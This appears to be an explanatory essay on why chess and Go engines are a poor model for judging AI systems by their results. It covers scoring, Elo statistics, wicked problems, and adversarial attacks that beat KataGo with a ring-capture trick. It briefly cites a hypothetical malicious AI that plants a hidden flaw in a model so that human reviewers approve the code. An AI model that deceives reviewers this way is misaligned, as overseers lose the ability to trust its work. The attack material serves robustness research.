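# Why superhuman game-playing systems are a misleading model of judging AI outcomes

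## What do chess and Go engines seem to show about judging AI?

The strongest chess and Go engines, the programs that play these games, now play better than any human. Their moves often baffle the best human players, but nobody has trouble seeing who won. People often conclude from this that when any artificial intelligence (AI) system becomes too capable for anyone to follow its reasoning, people can still supervise it by looking at its results. How far this holds depends on how closely the rest of the world resembles a board game. The usual example given in support is a single Go move from March 2016.

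### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo, an engine from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four. On the thirty-seventh move of the second game, on 10 March, AlphaGo, playing black, placed a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to one Lee had just placed.

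Go players value the corners and edges most, because territory is easiest to secure there, and this stone seemed to let Lee secure the whole right side. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank commenting live in English, took the move for a transmission error, as the computer scientist Ken Regan reported during the match in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016). It was a sensible guess, since a member of DeepMind's team was placing the stones by hand for the program. Regan himself first thought it looked like a beginner's move. Other viewers thought it must be a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. Lee left his chair while his clock ran, and took more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes to answer.

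Google reported after the match that, according to AlphaGo's own data, the chance of a human playing move 37 in the second game was one in 10,000. DeepMind had trained one of AlphaGo's neural networks on 30 million moves from expert games until it predicted the human move 57 percent of the time, according to Google's *AlphaGo*. A network of that kind can also estimate how unlikely a human would be to play a given move, but that doesn't show whether the move is good. Google gives the same one in 10,000 for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match, and a plain blunder could be just as unlikely.

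Lee resigned the second game after 211 moves, a few points behind. Opinion of move 37 changed almost at once. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) reports Redmond saying that day that AlphaGo had made "innovative and dangerous looking moves" and made them work. On the same day, Kierulf's *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016) praised the "creative shoulder hit of 37" (a shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one) for making sense of an odd exchange that AlphaGo had begun at move 15. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that this move changed his mind. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive and writes that, a hundred or so moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo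 to win.

Regan was more careful, writing that move 37 did not win the game and pointing to an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. An Younggil, another professional, also thought that control changed hands several times, and he admired Lee's reply to the move. Lee said he never felt he was leading. So the experts still disagreed about the course of the game after it was over, and they had come to think better of the strange move mainly because AlphaGo won.

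### Some terms

An *outcome* is everything that follows from an action, whether or not anyone measures it. The outcome of AlphaGo's play in Seoul included a surge in sales of Go boards in Korea and a million dollars in prize money for charities, both of which Google mentions, as well as whatever the defeat did to Lee. The *score* is the part of the outcome that people measure and use to judge the system. In Seoul, it was whether AlphaGo won or lost each game. (Go players also count points, but only to decide who won.) A *win condition* is a rule, fixed in advance, that defines which final states count as success. The Seoul games used the Chinese rules, which compare the area each side holds, and White received 7.5 extra points for moving second. A player who resigned lost.

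The *reward* is the number that training pushes a system to increase. AlphaGo's reward depended on whether it won, not by how much. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Spectators use a player's lead in points as a proxy for the chance of winning, which works fairly well between two humans but worked badly for AlphaGo. Given a choice between an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points and a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half, AlphaGo would choose the narrow win. Late in the second game, its move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators said it looked like a blatant mistake. An Younggil suggested that it might be better to read such a slack-looking move as a declaration of victory.

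*Ex ante approval* means judging a plan before anyone carries it out, and *ex post judgment* means judging it afterward by its results. If DeepMind had needed Redmond's approval for every move, he would very probably have rejected move 37, and AlphaGo would have had to play something closer to what he expected. Judging ex post, he said that AlphaGo had played a beautiful game.

### The argument in steps

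With these terms in hand, the argument from games to AI in general runs as follows.

1. People cannot follow an engine's moves well enough to tell, at the time, whether the moves are good.
2. People can read the result of the game.
3. The results show that the engine plays well.
4. People can therefore judge other superhuman systems by their results too, without understanding what those systems do.

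The claim that people cannot follow the moves holds up well, even with hindsight. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reports that professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's unfamiliar openings in tournaments, although no one fully understood how certain of them led to victory. One was an early invasion of the corner at the three-three point. The players who tried it had not yet won consistently, perhaps because they did not know how to follow it up.

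People can judge the result of a game without understanding the engine's moves, and they can also use results to measure how much stronger one player is. In Go, the weaker player may start with a handicap of extra stones, so people can measure the gap between two players by changing the handicap until each wins about half the games. Lantz's *Go Lives* discusses a match in which Shin Jinseo, the top human player, took a two-stone handicap against the engine KataGo, which is worth roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two. Three games are too few for a precise measurement, but the method is sound.

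The dispute is about the last step of the argument, which goes from board games to other problems. That step concerns how people would know that an AI system had found something good. It is easily confused with a related claim that DeepMind's leaders have long made, which is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to find. After the Seoul match, Google wrote that the test boded well for solving other problems, because AlphaGo could find solutions that humans would not consider, and it named climate change and disease diagnosis as examples. Hassabis describes a case in which a system found something good and people can confirm it. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, had what he calls its own Move 37 moment when it discovered a new way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). Anyone who doubts such a method can work through the algebra, but there is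 no comparable way to check a climate proposal, however brilliant it may be.

### Yudkowsky on predicting the winner

Most of the argument's support comes from two writers. The older source is *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky believes that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays better than a certain ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", but he plays too weakly himself to tell their moves apart. If asked to guess the next move in any position, he would name whatever looked best to him, so his guess would be the same for both players. The essay starts from the question of what his belief that Kasparov is better amounts to.

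His answer is that the belief is about how the game ends. The possible final positions fall into wins for Kasparov, draws, and wins for Mr. G, with a resignation counting as a loss for the player who resigns. Thinking Kasparov is the better player means putting more probability on the class of positions in which he wins. Each class contains a vast number of positions, so the prediction is vague about the final board, but a draw or a win for Mr. G would still count against it. Someone can hold the belief with confidence without knowing how Kasparov will win.

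Yudkowsky then gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. To do so, he says he must know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. Likewise, he can predict the result of the chess game because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve, and he limits this claim with the phrase "Within the confines of the chess board".

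A commenter on the essay objects that none of this is strange. The owner of a thermostat set to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and who is in the room. Similarly, the commenter says, Kasparov's track record shows that he can beat ordinary masters, and that is enough to predict that he will. The objection makes such predictions somewhat less mysterious, but they still require knowing what the system is aiming for, just as predicting the temperature requires knowing the thermostat's setting.

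Yudkowsky's essay supports the argument from games less than it first seems to. He starts with a goal he knows and a skill he already credits, and predicts a result he has not yet seen, whereas the argument from games is an inference from good results to confidence in a system whose goal may be in doubt. This difference hardly matters in chess, because the rules settle what a player is supposed to be trying to do, but it could matter a great deal in the car. If the friend secretly wanted Yudkowsky to miss his flight, greater driving skill would make that result more certain, and a passenger who did not know the city would notice nothing wrong for most of the ride.

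### Leike on evaluation and generation

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike gives five reasons for optimism about OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. One is that evaluation is easier than generation. In many fields, he argues, judging a piece of work takes less ability and effort than producing it. If so, people can supervise work they could not have done themselves.

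Leike argues that any sport or game worth watching must have this property, because the audience has to be able to tell who won, who is ahead and who is playing brilliantly, while playing well has to be hard enough to set the best apart. He also cites mathematical problems whose solutions are far easier to check than to find, and consumer goods such as smartphones, which buyers can compare without being able to build one. His most detailed example is academic review. A paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours of work or more, and its reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. Leike leaves open whether NeurIPS papers advance knowledge, and claims only that the principle holds for the task of writing a paper that gets accepted. In the terms above, acceptance is a score, while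 advancing knowledge is part of the wider outcome.

Leike also names cases where evaluation is harder than generation. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine, and easier to encrypt a picture of a dog than to recognise that a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. Two of his caveats bear on superhuman systems. The first concerns adversarial inputs, which are designed to fool the evaluator. Leike notes that even superhuman Go programs have simple exploits, and he imagines a malicious AI that plants a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, so that a human reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the code.

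The other caveat is that evaluators cannot always get feedback from the real world. Leike asks whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the evaluator is not allowed to run it. If people fear that the code contains a trojan (a hidden malicious function), they have to review it before running it, and he allows that rewriting it from scratch might be less work than finding the flaw. This weakens the argument from games, because judging a plan ex post requires someone to carry it out. When carrying it out is dangerous, people have to rely on ex ante approval, the kind of judgment that failed on move 37.

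Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* comes closest to the popular form of the argument. He says chess is really easy to evaluate because one can look at who won without understanding the strategy. But when he asks whether anyone has a good system for figuring out which economic policies are good, he answers, "I don't know." He also expects AI systems to take on tasks that people can no longer reliably evaluate, and he proposes that other AI systems help, for instance by pointing out possible bugs that a person can then confirm.

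Neither Yudkowsky nor Leike holds that good results are enough to justify trusting any system that nobody understands. Yudkowsky's argument requires a known goal, and his chess example covers only what happens on the board. Leike describes a general tendency with exceptions, and his plan for an AI that does alignment research explicitly avoids using long-term real-world outcomes to supervise it. Nor does he regard game-playing systems as a hopeful model. He writes that agents trained from scratch to win games would have learned little about human values, and that he was optimistic partly because language models had overtaken them.

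### Who is ahead?

Leike's spectators can tell who is ahead during the game, which the crude version leaves out. He mentions looking at material and position in chess, and adds that judging position well can be difficult. When humans play each other, such judgments are very useful, because they let an informed audience notice that a plan is going wrong long before the end.

Experts find it harder to judge who is winning when one player is a superhuman engine. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in Seoul, the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead, even though AlphaGo's estimate had favoured AlphaGo from the midway point, as Hassabis said in the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). Hassabis told the press conference that his team, which had built AlphaGo, "weren't that confident" towards the end, because the commentators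 kept changing their minds while AlphaGo's estimate kept rising. AlphaGo's estimate turned out to be better than the commentators' judgement.

While the match was still in progress, Regan wondered who besides AlphaGo could check the commentators' opinions. By the following year, DeepMind was routinely using AlphaGo in much the same way. When AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie, its lead researcher, David Silver, used its evaluation of the position to judge how well Ke had played. This is probably the best method available for Go, but it has an obvious weakness as a form of supervision, since the system supplies the evidence about its own performance. The final result is the only evidence people can still interpret without the engine's help, so they have to rely mostly on that.

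## Why is the result of a game so easy to judge?

Several features of chess and Go make their results easy to judge. Most make the result of a single game clear, and the rest make it easy to collect many results, which matters because the better player sometimes loses.

### What the rules do for the judge

The rules of a game include its win condition. In a 1999 survey of game-playing programs, the computer scientist Susan Epstein made such a rule part of her definition of a game. To recognise a win by checkmate in chess, a judge has to confirm that the king is under attack and that no legal move can save it, which takes some care but no skill at choosing moves. In Go, the judge counts points, and the half point in White's bonus rules out a tie. Since the players accept the rules before they start, a judge who dislikes the winner's style cannot change the standard afterwards. Someone who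 thought move 37 was a mistake would have scored the game the same way as someone who admired it.

The rules also list the permitted moves. A Go player may place a stone on an empty point, with a few restrictions, or pass, or resign. Checking whether a move is legal is mechanical, so an arbiter can do it even when nobody understands the move's purpose. If an engine wins using only legal moves, nobody needs to ask whether its method was acceptable, because the players agreed in advance to everything the rules allow.

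The two players want opposite things and still agree about who won. Their agreement is good evidence, since the loser has every reason to look for a fault in the result. The judge also doesn't have to test the winner's play, because a competent opponent spends the whole game looking for weaknesses in it. This works best with exactly two players. With more, some can collude, or one bad player can make a mediocre one look good. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) says this is partly why two-player poker allows a clear winner.

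Nothing off the board counts, so the judge can ignore an exhausted loser or a large electricity bill.

Games also end, usually within hours. According to Epstein, the rules can stop even a game that the players would not finish themselves, for instance when the same position keeps recurring. The judge therefore knows when to look at the result, and sees it soon enough to compare it with the play that produced it.

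Lastly, players can reset the board and play again with almost no effort. Losing one game doesn't harm the next, and two engines can play each other all night unattended. People can therefore judge which player is better, as well as who won a particular game.

### From results to ratings

Chess players answer that question with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, and people who test engines use versions of it too. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. If the stronger player is d points ahead, that player's expected score per game is

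E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91. After a game, the player who did better than the formula predicted gains points and the other loses them. Only differences matter, so engines that no human can beat can still earn ratings by playing each other.

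Nobody has to understand a single move to calculate a rating, but the calculation does need enough games. Over n games, luck typically shifts a player's average score by about s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of one result, a measure of how widely results spread. For two closely matched players who never draw, s is about 0.5. Statisticians often ask for a test that declares a difference between equal players only 5 percent of the time (95 percent confidence) and detects a real difference 80 percent of the time (80 percent power). To meet both demands, the gap between the stronger player's expected score and 0.5 has to be about 2.8 times s/√n. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the confidence, and 0.84, for the power. Solving for n gives

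n = (2.8 × s / gap)²

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a gap of 0.14, so n is about 100 games. A lead of 10 points gives a gap of 0.0144, so n is about 9,500.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected score of the stronger player | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | about 30 |
| 100 | 0.64 | about 100 |
| 50 | 0.57 | about 380 |
| 10 | 0.514 | about 9,500 |

Halving a small lead roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. Draws reduce that number somewhat by making the results less spread out, but halving the lead still roughly quadruples it. At one minute per game, two engines can play 9,500 games in under a week on one machine, provided the testers vary the opening positions so that the engines don't repeat the same games. Two people playing one game a day would need 26 years, and a policy that produces one result a year would take a century to produce 100.

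By this standard, the five games in Seoul were too few to measure the difference in strength between AlphaGo and Lee with any precision, even though the result of each game was beyond dispute. If the two had been equally strong, one or the other would still have won at least four of the five games 37.5 percent of the time, and all five in one match out of 16.

### Poker, where luck hides skill

In poker, it is just as easy to see who won a hand, because one player ends up with the chips. But the winner depends a lot on the cards, so a single hand is very weak evidence of skill.

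Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus played four top professionals in January 2017 at no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet as much as they have. The match took 20 days and 120,000 hands. Libratus won by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of account). Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which means that a result this lopsided would be very rare between equally good players. The p-value is calculated as if the hands were independent, which is only roughly true because both sides adapted during the match. It implies that the standard deviation of a single hand was roughly 14 big blinds, almost a hundred times Libratus's average profit. Under the formula above, detecting this margin, which Brown and Sandholm call massive, would take around 70,000 hands.

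Two years earlier, even 80,000 hands had not been quite enough to settle a match. Claudico, another program from Carnegie Mellon University, lost to four specialists by about 0.09 big blinds per hand, while either side could win or lose up to 200 big blinds on one hand. Sam Ganzfried, who helped build the program, reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) that the result was significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95 percent. This was despite the organisers' attempt to reduce luck by dealing every hand twice, in separate rooms, with the two sides' cards swapped. Suppose one human holds a pair of aces against Claudico's kings and wins $5,000, while a teammate in the other room holds the kings against Claudico's aces and loses $10,000. Claudico is $5,000 ahead after both sides have played the same cards, even though anyone watching only the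 first room would think the human had outplayed it.

Techniques of this kind are called variance reduction, and researchers use them because without them, people would have to play far more hands than they have time for. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) cites the Claudico match, whose result was on the very edge of statistical significance, to show why poker needs a more elaborate method called AIVAT. This method estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that beat professionals by 0.492 big blinds per hand, give or take 0.220, over 44,852 hands. After an adjustment for luck, the estimate was 0.486, give or take 0.040. Getting a margin of error that small from the raw results would have taken about 30 times as many hands.

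When a poker score is adjusted for luck, people can't read it by counting chips. Dong Kim lost the least of the four professionals who faced Libratus, but *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) warns that luck played too large a part for anyone to rank the four against one another. Kim later played 7,500 hands against a newer program. His pay depended on a luck-adjusted score, so he did not know exactly how well he was doing while he played.

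Luck also makes it hard to judge a strange style of play by its results. Poker manuals treat limping, which means opening a hand by matching the big blind instead of raising, as a mark of bad players. Claudico limped on close to 10 percent of its hands, and Ganzfried thinks it made a profit on them overall, based on the human players' analysis of the match. But Claudico lost the match, so someone who looked only at the final result would have counted it as evidence against limping.

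### Chess problems and city planning

Results are much harder to judge when the task is to improve a city. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber argue that planners and other professionals had wrongly assumed they could solve social problems the way scientists and engineers solve theirs. They call a problem "tame" if its aim is clear and people can tell whether someone has solved it. Their examples are solving an equation, working out the structure of a chemical compound, and forcing checkmate in five moves. "Wicked" problems, a term they use without moral judgement, have neither advantage. They include nearly all public policy questions, such as where to build a freeway or how to change a tax.

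Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems, and several are the opposite of the features that make chess easy to judge. For example, wicked problems have no stopping rule. A person solving a chess problem is done when they find the mate, but a planner could always improve the plan with more work and stops when time, money or patience runs out. The problem itself doesn't determine when a judge should look at the result.

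Solutions to wicked problems are also good or bad, rather than true or false like the answer to an equation. Many groups may judge a plan, but none has the authority to set the standard, and their judgments tend to follow their interests and values. Rittel and Webber imagine a city that blames street crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Over the following years, arrests and offences both rise, though offences rise slightly more slowly than the national economy grows. Supporters of the plan can point to the arrests, claim that crime would have risen even faster without the extra officers, or ask for more time. Critics can point to the offences. Both sides may be reading the same figures correctly, but they have no rule for which figure decides whether the plan worked, whereas the rules of Go make the count of points decisive.

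The same example shows why a list of permitted moves is useful. Nobody has listed what a government may do about street crime. Rittel and Webber mention disarming the police, repealing the laws that make certain acts criminal, and shooting all criminals. Repealing the laws would lower the crime figures by changing what counts as crime, and shooting criminals would lower them in a way hardly anyone would accept. When people might try anything, a judge has to look at how they achieved a good figure as well as at the figure itself.

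A wicked problem also has no immediate or ultimate test, whereas a chess player can test a solution on the spot. The effects of a plan keep spreading for a practically unlimited time, and later harm may outweigh the early benefits.

Finally, every attempt at a wicked problem is what Rittel and Webber call a "one-shot operation". A lost game of chess, they write, is "seldom consequential for other chess games or for non-chess-players". A city that builds a freeway to see how it works cannot easily correct it afterward, because it has already spent the money and changed many people's lives. For this reason, they say a planner, unlike a scientist with a mistaken hypothesis, "has no right to be wrong". Because each attempt happens only once, the judge also lacks the repeated trials on which ratings depend.

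Rittel and Webber overstate their case when they claim that planners have "no opportunity to learn by trial and error". A city can learn from freeways built elsewhere, and a school authority can try out a new curriculum in a few schools first. Rittel and Webber reply that another city's subway may look like San Francisco's but serve commuters with quite different habits, and that the pupils in a trial carry its effects into adult life. These replies show that trials have lasting effects and that their lessons may not transfer, but not that planners can't learn from them.

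### Simon's doubts about chess

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, came close to the opposite conclusion in the same year, without mentioning Rittel and Webber. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) argues that no sharp boundary separates well-structured problems from the rest. The first requirement on his list of what people expect of a well-structured problem is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Simon thinks chess meets this requirement only in principle.

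Simon's argument is about how a player chooses a move. In theory, a player could find the best move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but this would take far too much computation. A chess program instead picks the move that does best on an approximate evaluation of the position. That move may be far from the one that wins, as the weak programs of the time showed. The opponent may then reply in a way the program did not expect, and the program cannot take its move back. Over a whole game, the player must repeatedly work out what the problem is. Simon concludes that chess is well structured in the small and ill structured in the large.

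Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of example. Rittel and Webber's example of a tame problem is a chess puzzle, mate in five moves, whose solution someone can check completely. Simon is thinking of a whole game against an opponent. His doubts don't affect how easy it is to judge the result, because checkmate is equally clear however badly structured the game was. They do matter to anyone who wants to judge the play before the game ends. Engines are much stronger than in 1973, but they still choose moves by estimating how good positions are, and the win condition still applies only when the game is over.

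Simon's wider claim is more useful for judging AI by its results. He writes that it is hardly an exaggeration to say there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that people have formalised. His main example is an architect designing a house. At first the architect has no definite test for a good design, but the work breaks down into parts that do have tests, such as a heating system that must keep the rooms at 70 degrees Fahrenheit. People can then judge the parts even when they have no rule for judging the whole. But Simon warns that an architect who solves the parts one at a time may neglect how they affect one another, and may not notice that the finished house violates a requirement an earlier version met.

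Researchers study games so much partly because games are convenient to study. In *Skill in Chess* (1973), Simon and Chase call chess an excellent model environment for psychology and compare its role to that of the fruit fly in genetics. Geneticists like fruit flies because they breed fast and cost little to keep. Epstein gives similarly practical reasons for research on games, such as unambiguous rules and goals that are easy to describe. People therefore chose games as a test of AI partly because the results are easy to judge, so games are a poor guide to how easy it will be to judge results elsewhere.

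### A checklist

Chess and Go have all seven of the features below, and two-player poker lacks only the last. Repetition can make up for luck, as it did for Libratus, but no number of repetitions will supply a missing win condition. For any other task, the questions to ask are these:

1. Win condition: does the task have one before the system starts work?
2. Listed moves: do the rules settle what the system may do, so that people can check its conduct without understanding its plan?
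3. Agreement: do people with opposed interests accept the same verdict?
4. Closed board: does the score include everything that matters to the people affected?
5. Early end: does the result arrive soon enough for people to act on it?
6. Cheap repetition: can people run the task again many times, with little cost when it fails?
7. Little luck: do the results depend mainly on how well the system performed?

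## What does a win leave unsaid, even in a game?

Chess and Go pass every test on this checklist, but a win in either game shows only that one player did better than one opponent on one occasion. The result alone doesn't show which moves were responsible, or how the winner would do against a different kind of opponent.

### Which moves deserve the credit?

AlphaGo played 106 of the 211 moves in its second game against Lee Sedol, and the win alone doesn't show which of them helped. Some presumably improved its position, and others may have been mistakes that Lee failed to exploit. The *credit assignment problem* is the task of working out how much each action contributed to a later result.

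The problem gets harder as the delay grows. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives an example from the video game Pokémon Red. A program learning the game may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge for winning an important battle. Walking out of a town into a forest earns nothing at the time, but the program can't reach the battle without such steps.

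A player can make a poor move and still win, so the result of one game doesn't show which moves were good. Go engines deal with this problem by playing an enormous number of games, over which such accidents tend to cancel out. KataGo learns by playing itself (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*), and part of its neural network learns to predict from a position who will win. It then chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations and comparing its predictions for them. People can use the same comparison to estimate how much a move in an old game helped or hurt, but that estimate comes from the engine, not from the result of the game.

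Such an estimate exists for move 37. David Silver said in an interview, which Dharna and colleagues reprint, that the move made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board "that ended up winning the game". One win can't show that a particular move decided the game. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played another exchange first and then the same move. This later engine's analysis suggests that the move was good, though perhaps slightly mistimed. It doesn't show that the move won the game, because some other move might have been nearly as good.

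KataGo can be wrong too. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tested it on Go endgames against a program that plays them perfectly, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8 percent of the matches. Nobody has a perfect program for a position as open as the one at move 37.

Chess engines also win without playing perfectly. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes tables of perfect play for chess endings with seven or fewer pieces, in which some wins take more than 500 moves. No chess program of the time would have found many of those moves without the tables. An engine can still win nearly all its games because it only has to make fewer serious mistakes than its opponents.

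A good result may also depend partly on how the opponent was set up. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, played 100 games of chess against the engine Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Critics objected that Stockfish had to spend exactly one minute on every move, whether easy or critical, and that it had too little memory for the computer it was running on. If they were right, part of AlphaZero's margin came from Stockfish's handicap.

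### Strong against whom?

A strategy can also win because of how opponents happen to respond to it. Meta's program Diplodocus plays Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and war in Europe, in a version where players may not talk. When it played Germany, it built mainly fleets, which are little use for defence, and left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that this was extremely effective. Most French players could have attacked but didn't, because they thought a German navy was no threat to them. The good results depended on that mistake, which future opponents might not make.

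Wang and colleagues looked for a weakness in KataGo, then the strongest public Go engine, by training a second program, the *adversary*, to beat it. In a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Outside the game, it could give KataGo's network any position and see what the network would play, but it could not inspect the network's internal values. KataGo stayed fixed during training, while the adversary learned from its own moves in their games and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

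The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules for computer Go, a few of the adversary's stranded stones stopped KataGo from scoring a large area that human players would normally have awarded to it. This looks more like a quirk of the rules than a weakness at Go. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

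They then trained another adversary, which exposed a real weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, which decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, goes through one such game, in which KataGo's estimate was over 90 percent by move 9. A strong human in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage at that point, but would easily have seen the later trap. In Seoul, AlphaGo's estimate had been a better guide to who was ahead than the commentators, but anyone relying on KataGo's estimate against this adversary would have been confident and wrong until almost the end.

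KataGo plays better when it searches more, and programmers measure the amount of search before each move in *visits*. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. The adversary beat it in 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at that setting. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move even on a high-end home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games.

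The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it, but humans can copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

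KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it for practice and analysis. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Competent opponents had missed it for about three years, even though they look for flaws in the winner's play.

More wins of the same kind would not have helped much. If an engine wins 1,000 games in a row, a standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of games) puts its true loss rate below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound holds only for opponents like those the engine has already faced, which excludes an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

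KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won again with a slightly different version of the same trick. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the first, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the second, they built a new engine with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type. They then trained fresh adversaries against each engine.

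| Engine | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same | 1,000,000 | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| The same | 10,000,000 | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
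| KataGo, May 2024, with more such training | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New engine with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made the engines harder to beat. One new adversary won 81 percent of its games against the nine-round version of KataGo at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might solve the problem. But every defended engine lost to some version of the ring attack, and human players could also carry out several of the new attacks.

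None of this makes KataGo a bad engine for the people who use it. Its record accurately reflects how it does against ordinary players, who don't have a copy of it to train against or the computing power to do so. Training the ring adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. But anyone who needs to know how KataGo does in its worst games can't learn much from its record.

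### Can one number measure strength?

KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversary. This is a *cycle*, as in rock-paper-scissors, and Elo ratings cannot describe one. Leaving draws aside, the formula for expected scores implies that the odds of A beating B (the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss) are

odds(A beats B) = 10^((A's rating − B's rating)/400)

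When ratings set the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the product of those odds has to be 1 because the rating differences cancel. In a cycle, all three odds are greater than 1, so their product is too, and no choice of ratings can fit.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examines a cycle that earlier research had observed among three Go programs. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one relying on its value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other on its policy network, which proposes moves. The third was Zen, a separate program.

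| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Win rate predicted from Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

The Elo ratings predict the wrong winner in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues predicted all three correctly by adding two numbers for each program to represent its style. They also point out that a program's Elo rating can rise just because the organisers enter more copies of an opponent it beats. So even without luck, a ranking depends partly on which programs are in the tournament.

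Cycles may matter less among the very best players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, compare the strategies available in a game to a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The shape is wide in the middle and narrow at the upper end. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but nobody trying to win would use them. Roughly, the players use their early stones as a code to identify themselves, and whichever is supposed to lose does so on purpose. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the same spinning-top shape in chess.

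Wang and colleagues count their results against this picture, since KataGo is far stronger than any human and still belongs to a cycle. KataGo can fit the picture, but only at a lower position. In the simplest version that Czarnecki and colleagues study, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. A cycle cannot span layers, so KataGo would have to share a layer with the adversary and with the amateurs who beat the adversary, much lower than its record against ordinary opponents had suggested.

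### A high score without a win

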